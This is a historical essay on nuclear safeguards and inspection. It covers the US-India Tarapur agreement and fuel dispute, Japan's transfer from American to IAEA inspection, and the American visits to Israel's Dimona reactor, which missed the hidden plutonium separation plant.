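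American officials received rights at least as broad as those they had in Japan. After consulting India, the United States could send inspectors with "full access" to Tarapur, and to any Indian plant that converted, fabricated or reprocessed Tarapur's fuel, while the fuel was there. The inspectors could also visit other places, examine data and make their own measurements where relevant. They could see people too, a right the 1958 Japanese agreement had not spelled out. The station would report every month, far more often than the IAEA's 1961 rules required, and would report any loss of material as soon as it was discovered. In return, the United States promised to keep access to the minimum needed for effective verification.

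None of this applied to CIRUS, and India also kept some control over where inspectors could follow Tarapur's plutonium. After giving notice, it could remove plutonium from the agreement if it put an equal amount of the same type under safeguards. India could therefore process Tarapur's plutonium in its own plant without admitting inspectors, provided it had plutonium from another source to substitute. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, told the committee that the IAEA's procedures allowed the same kind of substitution.

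India's main promise was not to use American supplies for atomic weapons or any other military purpose, but the agreement defined an atomic weapon by the device's "principal purpose". A government could therefore argue that an explosive meant for mining or digging was not a weapon, which helps to explain why American officials worried in 1970 about how India would read its obligations.

### Concessions on equality

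In 1959 Bhabha had asked that India inspect itself, as Euratom did. India did not get this, but the inspection clause uses some similar language to the Euratom arrangement. It begins with "consultations and periodic exchanges of visits between the Parties", and then gives Indian officials the same access to Tarapur as American ones. India owned and ran the station, so this right added nothing in practice, but it let India present inspection as something the two governments did together.

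Other concessions had more substance. The United States guaranteed that it would not use plutonium it acquired from Tarapur, or an equal amount substituted for it, for weapons. Japan had received only a statement of American policy on this point in 1958. The United States was also prepared, in principle, to let the IAEA apply safeguards to that plutonium on American soil, though the offer opened nothing else in the American programme to inspection. Britain had considered a similar offer in 1960 and doubted that India would accept it.

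Smyth testified that India also felt strongly that it should not be the only government under IAEA safeguards. The United States therefore agreed that it would end the deal over a failure to agree on IAEA inspection only if its other bilateral partners had widely accepted the agency's safeguards, or terms similar to India's. The Europeans kept their exemption. When Senator Pastore, who now chaired the committee, asked whether the condition included Euratom, Smyth replied that the Americans had made it quite clear to the Indians that it did not, and that this had been "a difficult point".

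These terms dealt mainly with fairness and status. India gained little on foreigners entering its plants beyond the promise to keep visits to a minimum. Smyth thought that India had talked mostly about equipment but was also concerned about its sovereignty and about inspectors from another country. He told the senators that the Indians had begun to see that the benefits of safeguards, particularly international ones, outweighed these "psychological hesitations". But he was asking Congress to accept an agreement he had helped to negotiate, and India's reservation on equipment suggests that it had been persuaded about Tarapur and not about safeguards in general.

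### From American inspectors to the IAEA

When the talks began in 1962, the IAEA had no rules for reactors as large as Tarapur's, but the United States wanted India to commit to IAEA inspection once the agency was ready. Bhabha told Galbraith that the deal would collapse if it were placed under the IAEA. He would agree only to a clause promising that the two sides would consult about using the agency's services.

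In February 1963 Pastore wrote to Seaborg to complain that the United States was being too soft. He dismissed a promise of "sympathetic consideration" for IAEA safeguards as "pussyfooting", and said the time to set a precedent was now, while India wanted American finance for a project costing over $100 million. Seaborg answered that his negotiators were pressing hard, and talks with Bhabha resumed in Washington on 4 March.

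The final text went well beyond sympathetic consideration. The two governments agreed in principle to ask the IAEA for a transfer agreement once the agency had adopted rules for large reactors, provided those rules were generally consistent with the bilateral safeguards. If they could not settle the terms, either government could end the whole agreement but had to give the other time to adjust. James Ramey, an AEC commissioner, acknowledged "a little help from the Joint Committee" in persuading the Indians.

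India obtained the right to hold off the IAEA until Tarapur had reached "reliable full-power operation", which the agreement set at one year after the station first ran at full power for 100 hours without a break. Until then the inspectors would be American. Although India had complained about foreign inspectors, it had also argued that the United States might keep a part in the inspections for a trial period after the IAEA arrived, while the agency was still testing its new system. The United States wanted the IAEA to take over the main responsibility from the start.

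In 1963 the Karachi newspaper Dawn gave a hostile explanation for India's preference. It reported that the deal overrode international inspection and control, and that political observers believed India would find it easier to convince the Americans than the IAEA that it had to divert the technology to bombs because of China. Dawn was right that India preferred American inspectors and would have them first, but the IAEA was not excluded, since the joint statement of 29 June had already described the plan to hand inspections over to it. Dawn's account of the motive was speculation in a rival country. India would have run a large risk by diverting the technology, because the United States could demand the return of both the reactors and the fuel if India broke the terms and did not correct the breach.

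India also had more ordinary reasons to prefer American safeguards to the IAEA's. Nobody had yet tried the IAEA's rules on a station this large, and the rules were not final when India signed. Smyth said that neither government wanted to commit itself irrevocably before seeing what the agency adopted.

The transfer agreement came into force on 27 January 1971, nearly seven and a half years after the bilateral agreement. Most of that gap came from the original terms. The IAEA's Board of Governors had provisionally approved rules for large reactors in June 1963, and American officials expected formal adoption early in 1964. India was then entitled to wait until the station was operating. Tarapur entered commercial operation in October 1969, and the three parties signed about 15 months later. The Board had approved the transfer in February 1970. India seems to have used nearly all the time it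 had bargained for, but there is little sign that it delayed further.

Under the document, INFCIRC/154, the IAEA took over the American rights and duties in the inspection clauses of the 1963 agreement, so its inspectors had the same powers as the American ones. The parties suspended the American right to inspect whatever the IAEA covered, so India did not get the continuing American role it had suggested. The United States kept its other powers, including its say over reprocessing and the right to demand its supplies back. The IAEA also agreed to apply the same provisions to any Tarapur plutonium sent to the United States. The first list of items under safeguards included the two reactors and about 83 tonnes of uranium, containing nearly 1.9 tonnes of uranium-235.

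### The fuel dispute

After India's 1974 nuclear test, Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation With India* (Squassoni, 2006) explains that the law made American nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons conditional on full-scope safeguards, meaning safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The law counted India as a state without nuclear weapons. Tarapur was already under IAEA safeguards, and the plutonium for the test had come from another reactor, CIRUS, but India could now get American fuel for Tarapur only by accepting safeguards on all its other nuclear facilities.

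The 1978 article *U.S.-India safeguards dispute*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted 15 major Indian nuclear facilities in operation or under construction. The United States had supplied one of them, and 12 were outside IAEA safeguards. India said it would accept full-scope safeguards only if the superpowers agreed to a complete test ban, accepted the same safeguards themselves and made serious moves towards disarmament. This was a version of its 1960 objection that safeguards were discriminatory, and India did not give way.

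India had accepted inspectors at Tarapur in return for American credit and fuel, so its principles did not rule out every bargain. But in 1963 the United States had offered to build and supply a station and had asked to inspect only that station. In 1978 it was threatening to stop supplying Tarapur unless India admitted inspectors to 12 facilities, most of which it did not supply. India would also have had to give up the option of making weapons, which the Tarapur agreement had never required. The United States therefore had much too little leverage to secure inspections of the whole programme, although it had had enough to secure them at one plant.

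The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license further fuel. President Carter sent two more shipments by executive order, but support in Congress was slim, and the United States sent no more fuel after 1980. France then supplied Tarapur under the terms of the American agreement, until it too began to require full-scope safeguards. China took over, and Russia supplied fuel from 2001 to 2004, when it stopped because other exporting countries objected. The American refusal did not permanently cut off Tarapur's foreign fuel or open India's other plants to inspection.

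Indians regarded the refusal as a broken contract. *Who's a Nuclear Threat* (1983), an article republished by Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies, argues that the United States was obliged to supply the station for 30 years. The text of the 1963 agreement strongly supports this claim. It provided that the AEC "will sell" India all the enriched uranium that Tarapur needed, up to 14,500 kilograms of uranium-235, and the agreement was to last 30 years. India could not use enriched uranium from anyone else. The United States could suspend the agreement if India broke its guarantees or the safeguards terms, but India had made its 1974 device without Tarapur's plutonium. Congress was free to change American law, but it was changing the terms of a sale after India had built a power station that depended on it. When Ramey defended the agreement in 1963, he said that the promise of long-term fuel would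 let other countries plan nuclear power on "a sound and reliable basis".

The refusal also weakened the American case for safeguards at Tarapur. India had put on record that it accepted them because the fuel would be American. Once American deliveries stopped, India could argue that this reason no longer applied. The argument became less pressing when France supplied fuel on the original terms.

The grievance lasted for decades. An Indian commentary, *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010), recalls that the Americans left Tarapur "high and dry" and warns that they had kept the right to suspend cooperation again. It dates the cut-off to the mid-1970s, several years earlier than Squassoni does. The two governments had already made a new bargain in July 2005. President George W. Bush promised to seek full civil nuclear cooperation, including fuel for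 Tarapur, and India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and place the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh presented this as India taking on the same responsibilities and receiving the same benefits as other leading nuclear countries, such as the United States.

India took more care over its fuel supply in 2008 than it had in 1963. In the *Official Text of India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Part I* (2008), it made access to reliable and uninterrupted supplies from several countries "an essential basis" of its consent to safeguards. It also wanted support for a fuel reserve that would last the lifetime of its reactors, and kept the right to take "corrective measures" if foreign supplies failed. In 1963 India had made only its acceptance of safeguards on equipment conditional on a promise of fuel, and had relied on one supplier to keep that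 promise.

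## Japan's turn from American to international inspection

On 23 September 1963, six weeks after India agreed to admit American inspectors to Tarapur, Japan became the first buyer to agree to exchange its American inspectors for the IAEA's. Most of the Japanese complaints on record were about how much say Washington had over Japan's plutonium and whether the Americans would bind themselves too, rather than about the American inspectors.

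### Complaints about the 1955 and 1958 agreements

Akiyama (2017), in *America's Nuclear Nonproliferation Order and Japan-US Relations*, recounts that the American occupation banned atomic research in Japan in September 1945. Ten years later the United States was offering to lease Japan reactor fuel. Japanese policymakers disagreed over whether to develop the technology at home or import it and start sooner. The Atomic Energy Basic Act of December 1955 favoured independence, at least in principle, and also required atomic work in Japan to be peaceful and democratic, with public results. A programme that ran on leased American uranium was hard to reconcile with the requirement of independence, and Japan's later disputes with the United States were mostly about this dependence.

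The practical complaints were modest. According to *日米原子力協力協定*, a history of the agreements by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (a state research body), the first two research reactors used up the six kilograms of uranium-235 that the 1955 agreement allowed. Japan wanted power reactors and more fuel, so it sought the broader agreement of 1958. At first, each fuel lease under the new agreement needed a separate deal between the governments. This took so long that in May 1961 they signed a single agreement to cover all the leases.

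The same history records that Japan thought it desirable to move safeguards to the IAEA, but it mentions no objection to the Americans who carried them out. This is only weak evidence that Japan raised none, since a short official account might well leave out old disputes. But other evidence also suggests that Japan did not object. Japan's first reactor started up in August 1957, so it was probably among the six whose early operation AEC teams had inspected without difficulty by mid-1958. In 1960, Japan voted for the IAEA's safeguards rules, which India was opposing.

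Japan was less content with how its own promises differed from the American ones. In May 1958 it had received only a statement of policy that the United States would put any surplus Japanese plutonium it bought to peaceful use. On 9 October the two governments signed a protocol that allowed the United States to buy the plutonium for peaceful purposes only. The text appears in the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *原子力の非軍事的利用に関する協力のための日本国政府とアメリカ合衆国政府との間の協定を改正する議定書*. The commission, which set Japan's atomic policy, described the protocol's two main points as the peaceful use of Japan's spent fuel and a larger supply of fuel. The American promise was now part of the agreement, though nobody could yet check that the United States was keeping it.

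### The plutonium dispute of October 1957

The sharpest dispute on record came while the two governments were negotiating the 1958 agreement. The Americans wanted safeguards to cover successive generations of plutonium. Ozga, citing an AEC memorandum of 23 October 1957, reports that Japan resisted because Article XII of the IAEA Statute, which sets out the agency's safeguards, did not explicitly require this coverage.

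American uranium produces a first generation of plutonium in a reactor. If Japan separated that plutonium and used it as fuel alongside uranium-238, some of the uranium-238 would turn into a second generation of plutonium, which Japan could separate and use to make a third. A breeder reactor, which makes more plutonium than it burns, might turn 100 kilograms of the first generation into 120 kilograms of the second. If safeguards stopped at the first generation, inspectors could follow the 100 kilograms until the reactor consumed them, but would have no right to follow the 120 kilograms that replaced them, even though the new plutonium would be just as usable in a bomb.

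Japan had good reasons to worry about safeguards that never ended. It had very little uranium, and reusing plutonium would let it get more energy from each tonne it imported. Akiyama writes that Japan hoped a national fuel cycle would make its programme more autonomous. Under the American proposal, one delivery of uranium would give the United States inspection rights and a say over storage and reprocessing. These rights would cover the plutonium made from that uranium, any further plutonium made from that plutonium, and the plants that handled each batch. Even if Japan had stopped buying American fuel, much of its plutonium could still have been under American conditions decades later.

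The American demand was reasonable as a check against weapons, because safeguards limited to one generation would have lapsed just as a country became able to supply itself. But it would also have given the United States lasting influence over Japan's energy industry, and a buyer could object to that without wanting a bomb or minding inspectors.

Japan was using the IAEA Statute to argue for lighter terms, which may be one reason it preferred the agency. Its preference also seems to have had little to do with Americans in particular. In the same month, the American embassy in London reported that Japan seemed to want the safeguards in its agreement with Britain transferred early to the IAEA.

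The 1958 agreement covered any material produced through the use of American fuel or an American reactor, which the United States could read as covering every later generation of material. The minutes that the two governments signed with their current agreement in 1987, which JAEA reprints, are more precise. American rights over storage, reprocessing and transfers abroad extend to later generations of plutonium only in proportion to the share of American material in the fuel that produced it. If a quarter of the fuel was American, the rights apply to a quarter of the plutonium. This reduction does not apply to plutonium made in American equipment.

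### Three tonnes of uranium

In September 1958 Japan asked the IAEA for three tonnes of natural uranium, about half of what it needed for JRR-3, the first reactor it had developed itself. JRR-3 was a research reactor of ten thermal megawatts. Like CIRUS in India, it used natural uranium and heavy water, so it too would make plutonium.

Japan had no obvious need to involve the IAEA. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *天然ウラン受入れに関する国際原子力機関との協定締結について* (1959) explains the request as part of a policy of making the agency the centre of international cooperation on atomic energy. The commission was also pleased that the deal had raised Japan's standing in the agency. Price was another attraction. Canada donated the uranium to the IAEA, which sold it to Japan for $35.50 a kilogram after Japan had argued for less than the world market price.

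The agency had never supplied nuclear material before and had no general safeguards rules. In January 1959 its staff sent the Board of Governors a draft agreement and a letter, whose terms Ozga sets out. Japan would promise not to use the uranium for military purposes and would accept restrictions on passing it on. The agreement declared the safeguards in the Statute relevant to the project and left the Board to settle further details after the Director General had consulted Japan. The letter listed the first measures, which would apply until the reactor started up. Japan would submit the reactor's design and its plans for making the fuel, send periodic and special reports, and accept inspections.

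The Board approved the reactor project that month but rejected both documents. Its members did not want to give the agency such broad discretion. They believed that when they accepted the Statute, safeguards were to be limited to what each arrangement required, and they thought the measures proposed for Japan were excessive. They also wanted to see a complete system with clear limits before approving any part of it. This was a fair request, because the letter covered only the period before start-up and nobody knew what would follow.

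Some members wanted much weaker safeguards, or none. South Africa, which exported uranium, feared setting an unwise precedent and doubted that three tonnes of uranium justified any safeguards. France, India and the United Arab Republic thought source material did not need them. India proposed that Japan only pledge not to divert the uranium, much as India had told Canada that its own word was enough at CIRUS. India may have been thinking mainly of its own future purchases. Japan, which would have benefited directly from weaker safeguards, does not appear among the objectors in Ozga's account.

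India's proposal failed. Japan and the agency signed the agreement on 24 March 1959, on terms close to the draft. The IAEA's *The Texts of Instruments Connected with the Agency's Supply of Uranium* (1959) contains the final agreement and letter. Japan had to explain how it would measure the plutonium in each used fuel element and what it planned to do about reprocessing. It had to report the location of each fuel element every six months, and any incident in which it lost more than 150 kilograms of uranium, or five per cent of the total. If Japan disputed a decision by the Board on safeguards, it could have to comply while the dispute continued.

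IAEA inspectors could take samples and measurements, and had access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone who handled the material. This access covered a reactor Japan had developed itself and uranium from Canada, and was broader than what Japan had expressly given the Americans in 1958. Japan volunteered for these inspections, so keeping foreigners out of its laboratories is unlikely to have been its main aim.

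In practice, Japan gave up little. The agency did not intend to send inspectors until JRR-3 was about to start up. The reactor started up in September 1962, but the Director General had already written to Japan that March to cancel the measures against diversion, because the supply had not brought Japan's natural uranium above the limit in the agency's 1961 rules. The letter appears in the IAEA's *The Texts of Instruments Connected with the Agency's Supply of Uranium* (1962). Japan was still bound by its promise of peaceful use, but no inspectors came to check the uranium. This was roughly the arrangement India had proposed, although India had lost the argument over principle.

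### How the 1963 transfer worked

The 1963 transfer agreement, which covered American supplies, was a much larger step. According to the text in the World and Japan Database, it suspended American safeguards rather than abolishing them. The suspension applied to each item that the IAEA took over, and the agency kept a list of these items.

When American fuel or equipment reached Japan, the two governments jointly notified the IAEA, normally within two weeks. The item went on a list of items under IAEA safeguards unless the agency replied within 30 days that it could not apply them. While an item was listed, the United States suspended its rights over it under Article IX of the 1958 agreement, including the rights to review designs, require records and send inspectors. The IAEA took on this work under its own 1961 rules and paid for its inspections.

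Japan also had to report any plutonium that it made with listed fuel or in a listed reactor, which was then added to the list. Plutonium made from that plutonium would be added as well. Formally, Japan had accepted the chain of safeguards that it resisted in 1957, with the IAEA in charge. At the time, however, the agency's rules covered only the first generation of plutonium, and the transfer covered only what the agency had procedures for. The United States kept its safeguards on everything else, including reactors of more than 100 thermal megawatts.

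Japan's first power reactor, designed by General Electric, was small enough to qualify. It began operating on 26 October 1963, and the transfer took effect six days later. JAEA says the transfer helped prompt the extension of IAEA safeguards to power reactors.

The agreement had two further advantages for Japan. First, the IAEA could not pass what it learned in Japan to any other state or company without Japan's consent. American inspectors were under a similar limit, but they worked for the government of a country whose companies sold reactors. Second, the agreement was partly reciprocal. The United States promised not to use listed plutonium from Japan for any military purpose, and it agreed to let IAEA inspectors check this on American soil. It could substitute an equal amount of other material, and the inspectors would then see only the substitute. Although this opened very little of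 the American programme to inspection, it gave Japan more than the uninspected written promise it had received in 1958.

American inspection rights could return in several ways. The transfer was to last four years, and any of the three parties could end it earlier with six months' notice. In either case the list would lapse and the suspension of American rights would end. If Japan lost patience with the IAEA and gave notice, it would therefore face American inspection again rather than none. The Board could also find that the agency was unable to apply its safeguards to a particular item, and the agency would then stop its work on that item until the problem was solved. The agreement did not state whether such an item would leave the list. Presumably it would have, since otherwise nobody would have had the right to inspect it.

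If Japan used listed supplies for a military purpose and did not correct the breach, the Board could report it, cut off the agency's help and call on the United States to demand its goods back.

### What Washington kept

The United States also kept the powers it held outside Article IX, over reprocessing, surplus plutonium and transfers to third countries. JAEA notes that the next agreement for cooperation, signed in 1968, still treated American safeguards rights as primary. The governments made IAEA safeguards the general rule only in March 1973, to match what was already happening.

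Their current agreement still has a fallback, and this one applies to both countries. If the IAEA stops applying the required safeguards in either country, the two governments must consult at once and, if that does not solve the problem, quickly agree on a substitute with equivalent effect. The substitute can include inspectors chosen by the other government, whom the host cannot unreasonably refuse.

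Of these powers, the one over reprocessing caused Japan the most trouble. The 1968 agreement let Japan reprocess American fuel in its own plants only if both governments agreed, and the transfer of inspections to the IAEA left this American veto in place. India's 1974 test had made Washington wary of reprocessing everywhere, and in 1977 the Carter administration pressed Japan not to start up its new plant at Tokai. After several rounds of talks, the two governments agreed in September that the plant could run for two years and handle 99 tonnes of fuel. Yamamura, Suda and colleagues (2014) write in *Study on the Effect of the U.S. Non-proliferation Policy* that the United States had not used the agreements to press Japan until the late 1970s, and that the Tokai dispute could have shaken the two countries' whole relationship.

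### From equality with Washington to equality with Euratom

The transfer also had not dealt with the discrimination objection, which Japan pressed hard in the late 1960s. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, required members without nuclear weapons, but not those with them, to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material.

In 1969, the year before it signed the treaty, Japan argued that inspections should treat it as the equal of the United States and the other nuclear-armed states. According to a Japan Times report on declassified diplomatic papers, the United States strongly resisted. Japan then asked for the same treatment as Euratom, the European community that the United States had allowed to inspect itself since 1958. The IAEA would use the Europeans' own inspections, and Japan wanted it to do the same with Japanese ones.

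Commercial rivalry probably explains part of this. Ozga finds that industrial countries on the IAEA's Board wanted to compete on equal terms with the nuclear-armed states, whose industries would escape safeguards. Japan had a growing industry to protect. Its 1968 agreement with Washington provided for 154 tonnes of uranium-235 for power stations, compared with 2.7 tonnes in the agreement ten years earlier. Japan's second demand was to be treated like West Germany or Italy, which had nuclear industries but no nuclear weapons. This was also much easier to meet than its first demand, because the United States did not have to open any of its own plants.

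Japan got most of what it asked for in the second demand. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 4 March 1977* (1978), issued as INFCIRC/255, covers all of Japan's peaceful nuclear material, whoever supplied it. Japan runs its own national system of safeguards, and the IAEA checks that system's findings. The two sides inspect at the same time, and the agency carries out routine inspections by watching the Japanese inspectors at work when that is enough for it to do its job. The agency must also take Japan's inspections into account when it decides how many inspectors to send and how often.

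These terms also partly met the sovereignty objection. The IAEA needs Japan's consent to each inspector, whereas the United States only had to consult Japan. If Japan refuses so often that it impedes inspections, the IAEA's Board can intervene. Japan can also keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises and have the IAEA examine it there.

The arrangement is still very different from India's self-inspection at CIRUS. The IAEA makes independent measurements, and it and Japan list in advance the checks that IAEA inspectors will do themselves. The inspectors can also do more than observe if unforeseen circumstances make this essential and urgent. In return for inspecting itself under supervision, Japan received a promise of treatment no less favourable than that of any other state or group of states. The promise applies only while Japan's system is as independent and technically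 effective as theirs.

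## Recipients that preferred American inspectors to international ones

Japan sought out the IAEA's inspectors, but Ozga finds that other importing states resisted when the United States asked them to transfer their safeguards to the agency.

### Why buyers resisted the transfer

In 1962, J. Robert Schaetzel, a State Department official, explained to colleagues why buyers preferred American inspectors to those of the IAEA. Buyers thought the agency was technically unqualified and badly run, and saw it as a political tool of the Cold War. They also feared it could become "an inadvertent cover for espionage activities by inspectors of undesirable nationality".

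The doubts about competence were fair at the time. The agency's rules were new, and in 1962 it cancelled the checks in Japan that would have given its inspectors some practice. The AEC, by contrast, ran its own reactors and had been inspecting American-built ones abroad since the late 1950s. The charge of inefficiency also had some basis, since the agency's Board of Governors had spent nearly two years arguing over a short set of rules.

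An American inspector could spy as easily as a Soviet one, so buyers who raised the fear of spies were worried about which government would get the information. The Euratom states had reasoned the same way in 1958. A country that already relied on the United States for its defence risked less by admitting American inspectors, and under a bilateral agreement it knew that its inspectors would be American.

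Schaetzel was reporting other governments' opinions secondhand, and Ozga does not name the buyers he meant. Some may have used the IAEA's faults as an excuse. Ozga describes delay as one of the standard ways states held off safeguards, along with playing suppliers off against each other and complaining in international meetings that the terms were excessive. A government that wanted no inspectors at all could gain years by insisting that the IAEA was not ready.

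Some complaints in Vienna were about inconvenience. When the Board discussed safeguards for a project in Norway, the Norwegians called them an unpleasant complication that would create extra work and might limit the free movement of materials from one reactor to another. Laboratory staff would have to record each transfer, and inspectors following the material would need to enter the second reactor as well. Several states objected to a requirement that the Board review the design of a Finnish project, since the agency was only helping with a "minor reactor". The objection that Ozga cites came from India, which had its own reasons for wanting less inspection, so it is poor evidence of what Finland thought.

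Norway and Finland were dealing directly with the IAEA, and neither complaint amounted to a request for American inspectors instead. Americans would also have needed records and access. But the two arrangements differed in who saw the designs. Under a bilateral agreement, a buyer showed them to the AEC. The IAEA's Board had 23 members in 1960, including the Soviet Union and several countries that hoped to sell reactors themselves.

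### American inspections in 1969

American inspectors kept working for years after the first transfer, which took place in Japan. In 1969 the AEC still carried out 52 inspections in five countries, according to a 1976 Senate report cited by Ozga. She does not name the countries, but India may well have been one, because the transfer at Tarapur had not yet happened.

Some transfers had to wait for the IAEA's rules on large reactors, so the figure does not measure how many buyers preferred American inspectors. But American officials clearly thought buyers needed persuading. To avoid discouraging them, the United States argued that supplier and recipient, rather than the agency, should decide which supplies required safeguards. It also wanted the IAEA to treat indefinite safeguards as a principle rather than a strict requirement, and the agency called them only "desirable" in its revised rules.

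### Israel's reactor at Soreq

American officials visited Israel's two reactors on very different terms. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) traces both reactors to the mid-1950s. In July 1956 Israel asked the AEC for help with a ten-megawatt reactor that would use natural uranium and heavy water, the same type as India's CIRUS. The AEC answered that Israel would need a new agreement with stricter safeguards, because such a reactor could produce plutonium, and Israel dropped the request.

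A year later Israel accepted a one-megawatt research reactor under the 1955 agreement, whose terms were light. An American company installed the reactor at Soreq, where it started up in June 1960. AEC inspectors visited about every six months, according to the National Security Archive, and in the mid-1960s the reactor came under IAEA safeguards. Israel therefore had no fixed objection to IAEA inspectors, though the reactor it let them into was small and of little use for making weapons.

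### The visits to Dimona

In 1957 Israel secretly arranged to buy a much larger reactor from France, for a site near Dimona in the Negev desert. The deal included an underground plant for separating plutonium, which Israel hid even from people who knew about the reactor. American officials didn't work out what Israel was doing there until the second half of 1960. On 19 December President Eisenhower told his advisers that he wanted the IAEA to inspect the site, and that Americans would not need to visit if it did. Cohen and Burr judge that Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, was very unlikely to accept IAEA safeguards.

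In February 1961 the Israeli ambassador, Avraham Harman, told the American secretary of state that Ben-Gurion entirely favoured a visit by representatives of one or more friendly powers instead, according to the U.S. State Department's *Inspection of Israel's New Atomic Reactor* (1961). American scientists went to Dimona that May. A second visit, in September 1962, lasted 45 minutes. Golda Meir, the Israeli foreign minister, later said that the Americans had chosen to keep it short, but the American ambassador, Walworth Barbour, denied this.

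From April 1963, President Kennedy pressed Israel to accept regular visits twice a year. His officials wanted two because a reactor of this size would be refueled about every two years if used for research, but roughly every six months if used to make as much weapons-grade plutonium as possible. With only one visit a year, Israel could remove a whole load of fuel unseen.

Ben-Gurion agreed to annual visits in a letter of 27 May, which Barbour (1963) forwarded to Washington in *Visits to Dimona*. He did not envisage formal American control like that at Soreq, because the United States had not helped to build Dimona. He wrote that a scientist from a neutral country would be as acceptable as an American. Evidently he was not asking for Americans in particular, and would accept either as long as the visitors came as guests, without the powers of a safeguards inspector.

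Kennedy then warned that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about Dimona. Ben-Gurion resigned before the letter reached him, so the warning went to his successor, Levi Eshkol. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that the Israelis were divided. Shimon Peres, the deputy defence minister, argued that a sovereign nation did not have to admit inspectors from a country that had played no part in building the reactor. Harman thought Israel should agree because the United States was a "real and valuable friend". Eshkol told Barbour that a sovereign state's word should be enough, and asked whether the United States expected to inspect India's nuclear work too. Ben-Gurion had already complained that Washington was not insisting on inspections in Arab countries. Israel thus objected on grounds of both sovereignty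 and discrimination shortly before it admitted the American inspectors.

After seven weeks Eshkol agreed in principle to visits but did not commit to two a year. George Ball, the under secretary of state, suggested in effect that Kennedy reply as though Eshkol had agreed to two. Kennedy's reply did not mention the disagreement, and Israel admitted American teams once a year from 1964 to 1969.

### Who went, and what they could ask

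A State Department official proposed that the AEC inspectors who checked Soreq go on to Dimona during the same trip. The AEC refused, fearing that other governments would suspect its inspectors of spying. One of its officials, Algie Wells, suggested sending other technical experts. He acknowledged that they could not check the accounts of nuclear material the way AEC inspectors did elsewhere, and that their visits would not show that Dimona's material was staying out of military use.

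The American team that arrived in Israel on 18 January 1964 had experience in reactor development and arms control but not in safeguards, and its report stayed in intelligence channels. Israel had admitted visitors who really were gathering intelligence, as Schaetzel's buyers feared the IAEA would.

Israel controlled the timing and agenda of the visits. Eshkol had agreed to a visit before the Dimona reactor started up, when more of its structure would be visible. When the Americans arrived, they learned that it had started on 26 December, though the Israeli atomic energy commission's website now gives the date as July 1963. For the next visit, in January 1965, Eshkol rejected the guidelines that Washington proposed and allowed one day instead of two, according to a study reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library. When the visitors asked about uranium bought abroad, the Israelis said the question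 was outside the scope of the visit and suggested raising it through diplomats. The State Department's executive secretary reported this to the White House and urged it to authorise talks on IAEA safeguards for all of Israel's nuclear facilities (Read 1965), but the IAEA has never inspected Dimona.

### Why Israel kept the IAEA out of Dimona

Israel would have found IAEA safeguards much harder to manage. In a June 1963 memorandum excerpted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*, American officials noted that the agency's minimum for a reactor of this size was two inspections a year, "with far more complete controls than Israel is prepared to allow us". Israel would have had to open its accounts, and it could not have settled the length of each inspection with a friendly ambassador.

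Eshkol also asked Washington not to tell Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, about the visits, because he did not want Nasser to be completely sure that Israel was not working towards a bomb. Regular IAEA inspections would have given Nasser some of that assurance. Egypt, then part of the United Arab Republic, had also been represented on the agency's Board in 1960. Eshkol did not say that he refused the IAEA to keep Nasser uncertain, but that would have been a strong reason.

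### What the visitors missed

The American inspectors never found the separation plant. Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*, which draws on documents released in 2024, says that Dimona's staff spent weeks before each visit disguising parts of the site. Israel finished the underground plant by 1965, was making weapons-grade plutonium by 1966 and assembled its first nuclear devices just before the June 1967 war. The American teams that visited in 1965, 1966 and 1967 all reported finding no sign of weapons work.

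The 1966 team allowed for a "bare possibility" that the reactor had produced about three kilograms of plutonium since the last visit, around half the amount in the Nagasaki bomb. The 1967 team was more confident, reporting in April that there was "no irradiated fuel reprocessing plant in existence or under construction" at Dimona. Israel was in fact reprocessing the used fuel every six months, though it had told the Americans that the fuel would probably go back to France. Kennedy had wanted visits at the same six-month interval.

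Other Americans were closer to the truth. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) describes a December 1960 report in which an intelligence committee said that Dimona would include a reprocessing plant and was for weapons. Later estimates treated the matter as unsettled. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, met Israeli officials in January 1965 and told the American embassy he was nearly certain that Israel had begun a weapons project, according to the National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception* (2020). In March 1967 the State Department's intelligence chief passed on a report from sources in Tel Aviv that the reprocessing plant was finished or nearly finished. The inspectors' visits may have done some harm by giving officials who doubted these warnings a reason to keep doubting them.

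IAEA inspectors might have done better. Israel described Dimona as a 24-megawatt reactor, small enough to fall under the agency's 1961 rules. Inspectors checking the accounts would have expected to see the used fuel, or evidence that France had received it. They would have had no right to search for an undeclared plant, but missing fuel would itself have been suspicious. Israel could have falsified its records as well as disguised its buildings, but keeping false accounts consistent from one inspection to the next is harder than preparing for a one-day tour.

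### What a friendly supplier could offer

The United States could keep its inspections secret, up to a point. Both governments hid the January 1964 visit, and the press did not learn of it. When Norway sold Israel 20 tons of heavy water for Dimona in 1959, the Norwegian foreign ministry likewise insisted on a right to inspect but kept the sale quiet to avoid trouble with Arab countries. The IAEA could promise to protect a buyer's technical information, but its Board had to approve the safeguards agreement, so it could hardly hide the inspections from other members.

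American discretion had limits because the United States had its own uses for what it learned. Kennedy wanted to reassure Nasser about Dimona, and President Johnson argued with Eshkol about doing so for much of the first half of 1964. With American inspectors, though, Israel had to argue about this with only one government.

Recipients could also get special terms more easily from one government than from an international agency. Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first director general, accused the United States of letting recipients make their own rules. He had a motive to say this, because every special arrangement weakened his agency's system, but the American treatment of Israel supports his accusation. The IAEA could not easily have given one member a shorter inspection or a list of forbidden questions, because others would have demanded the same.

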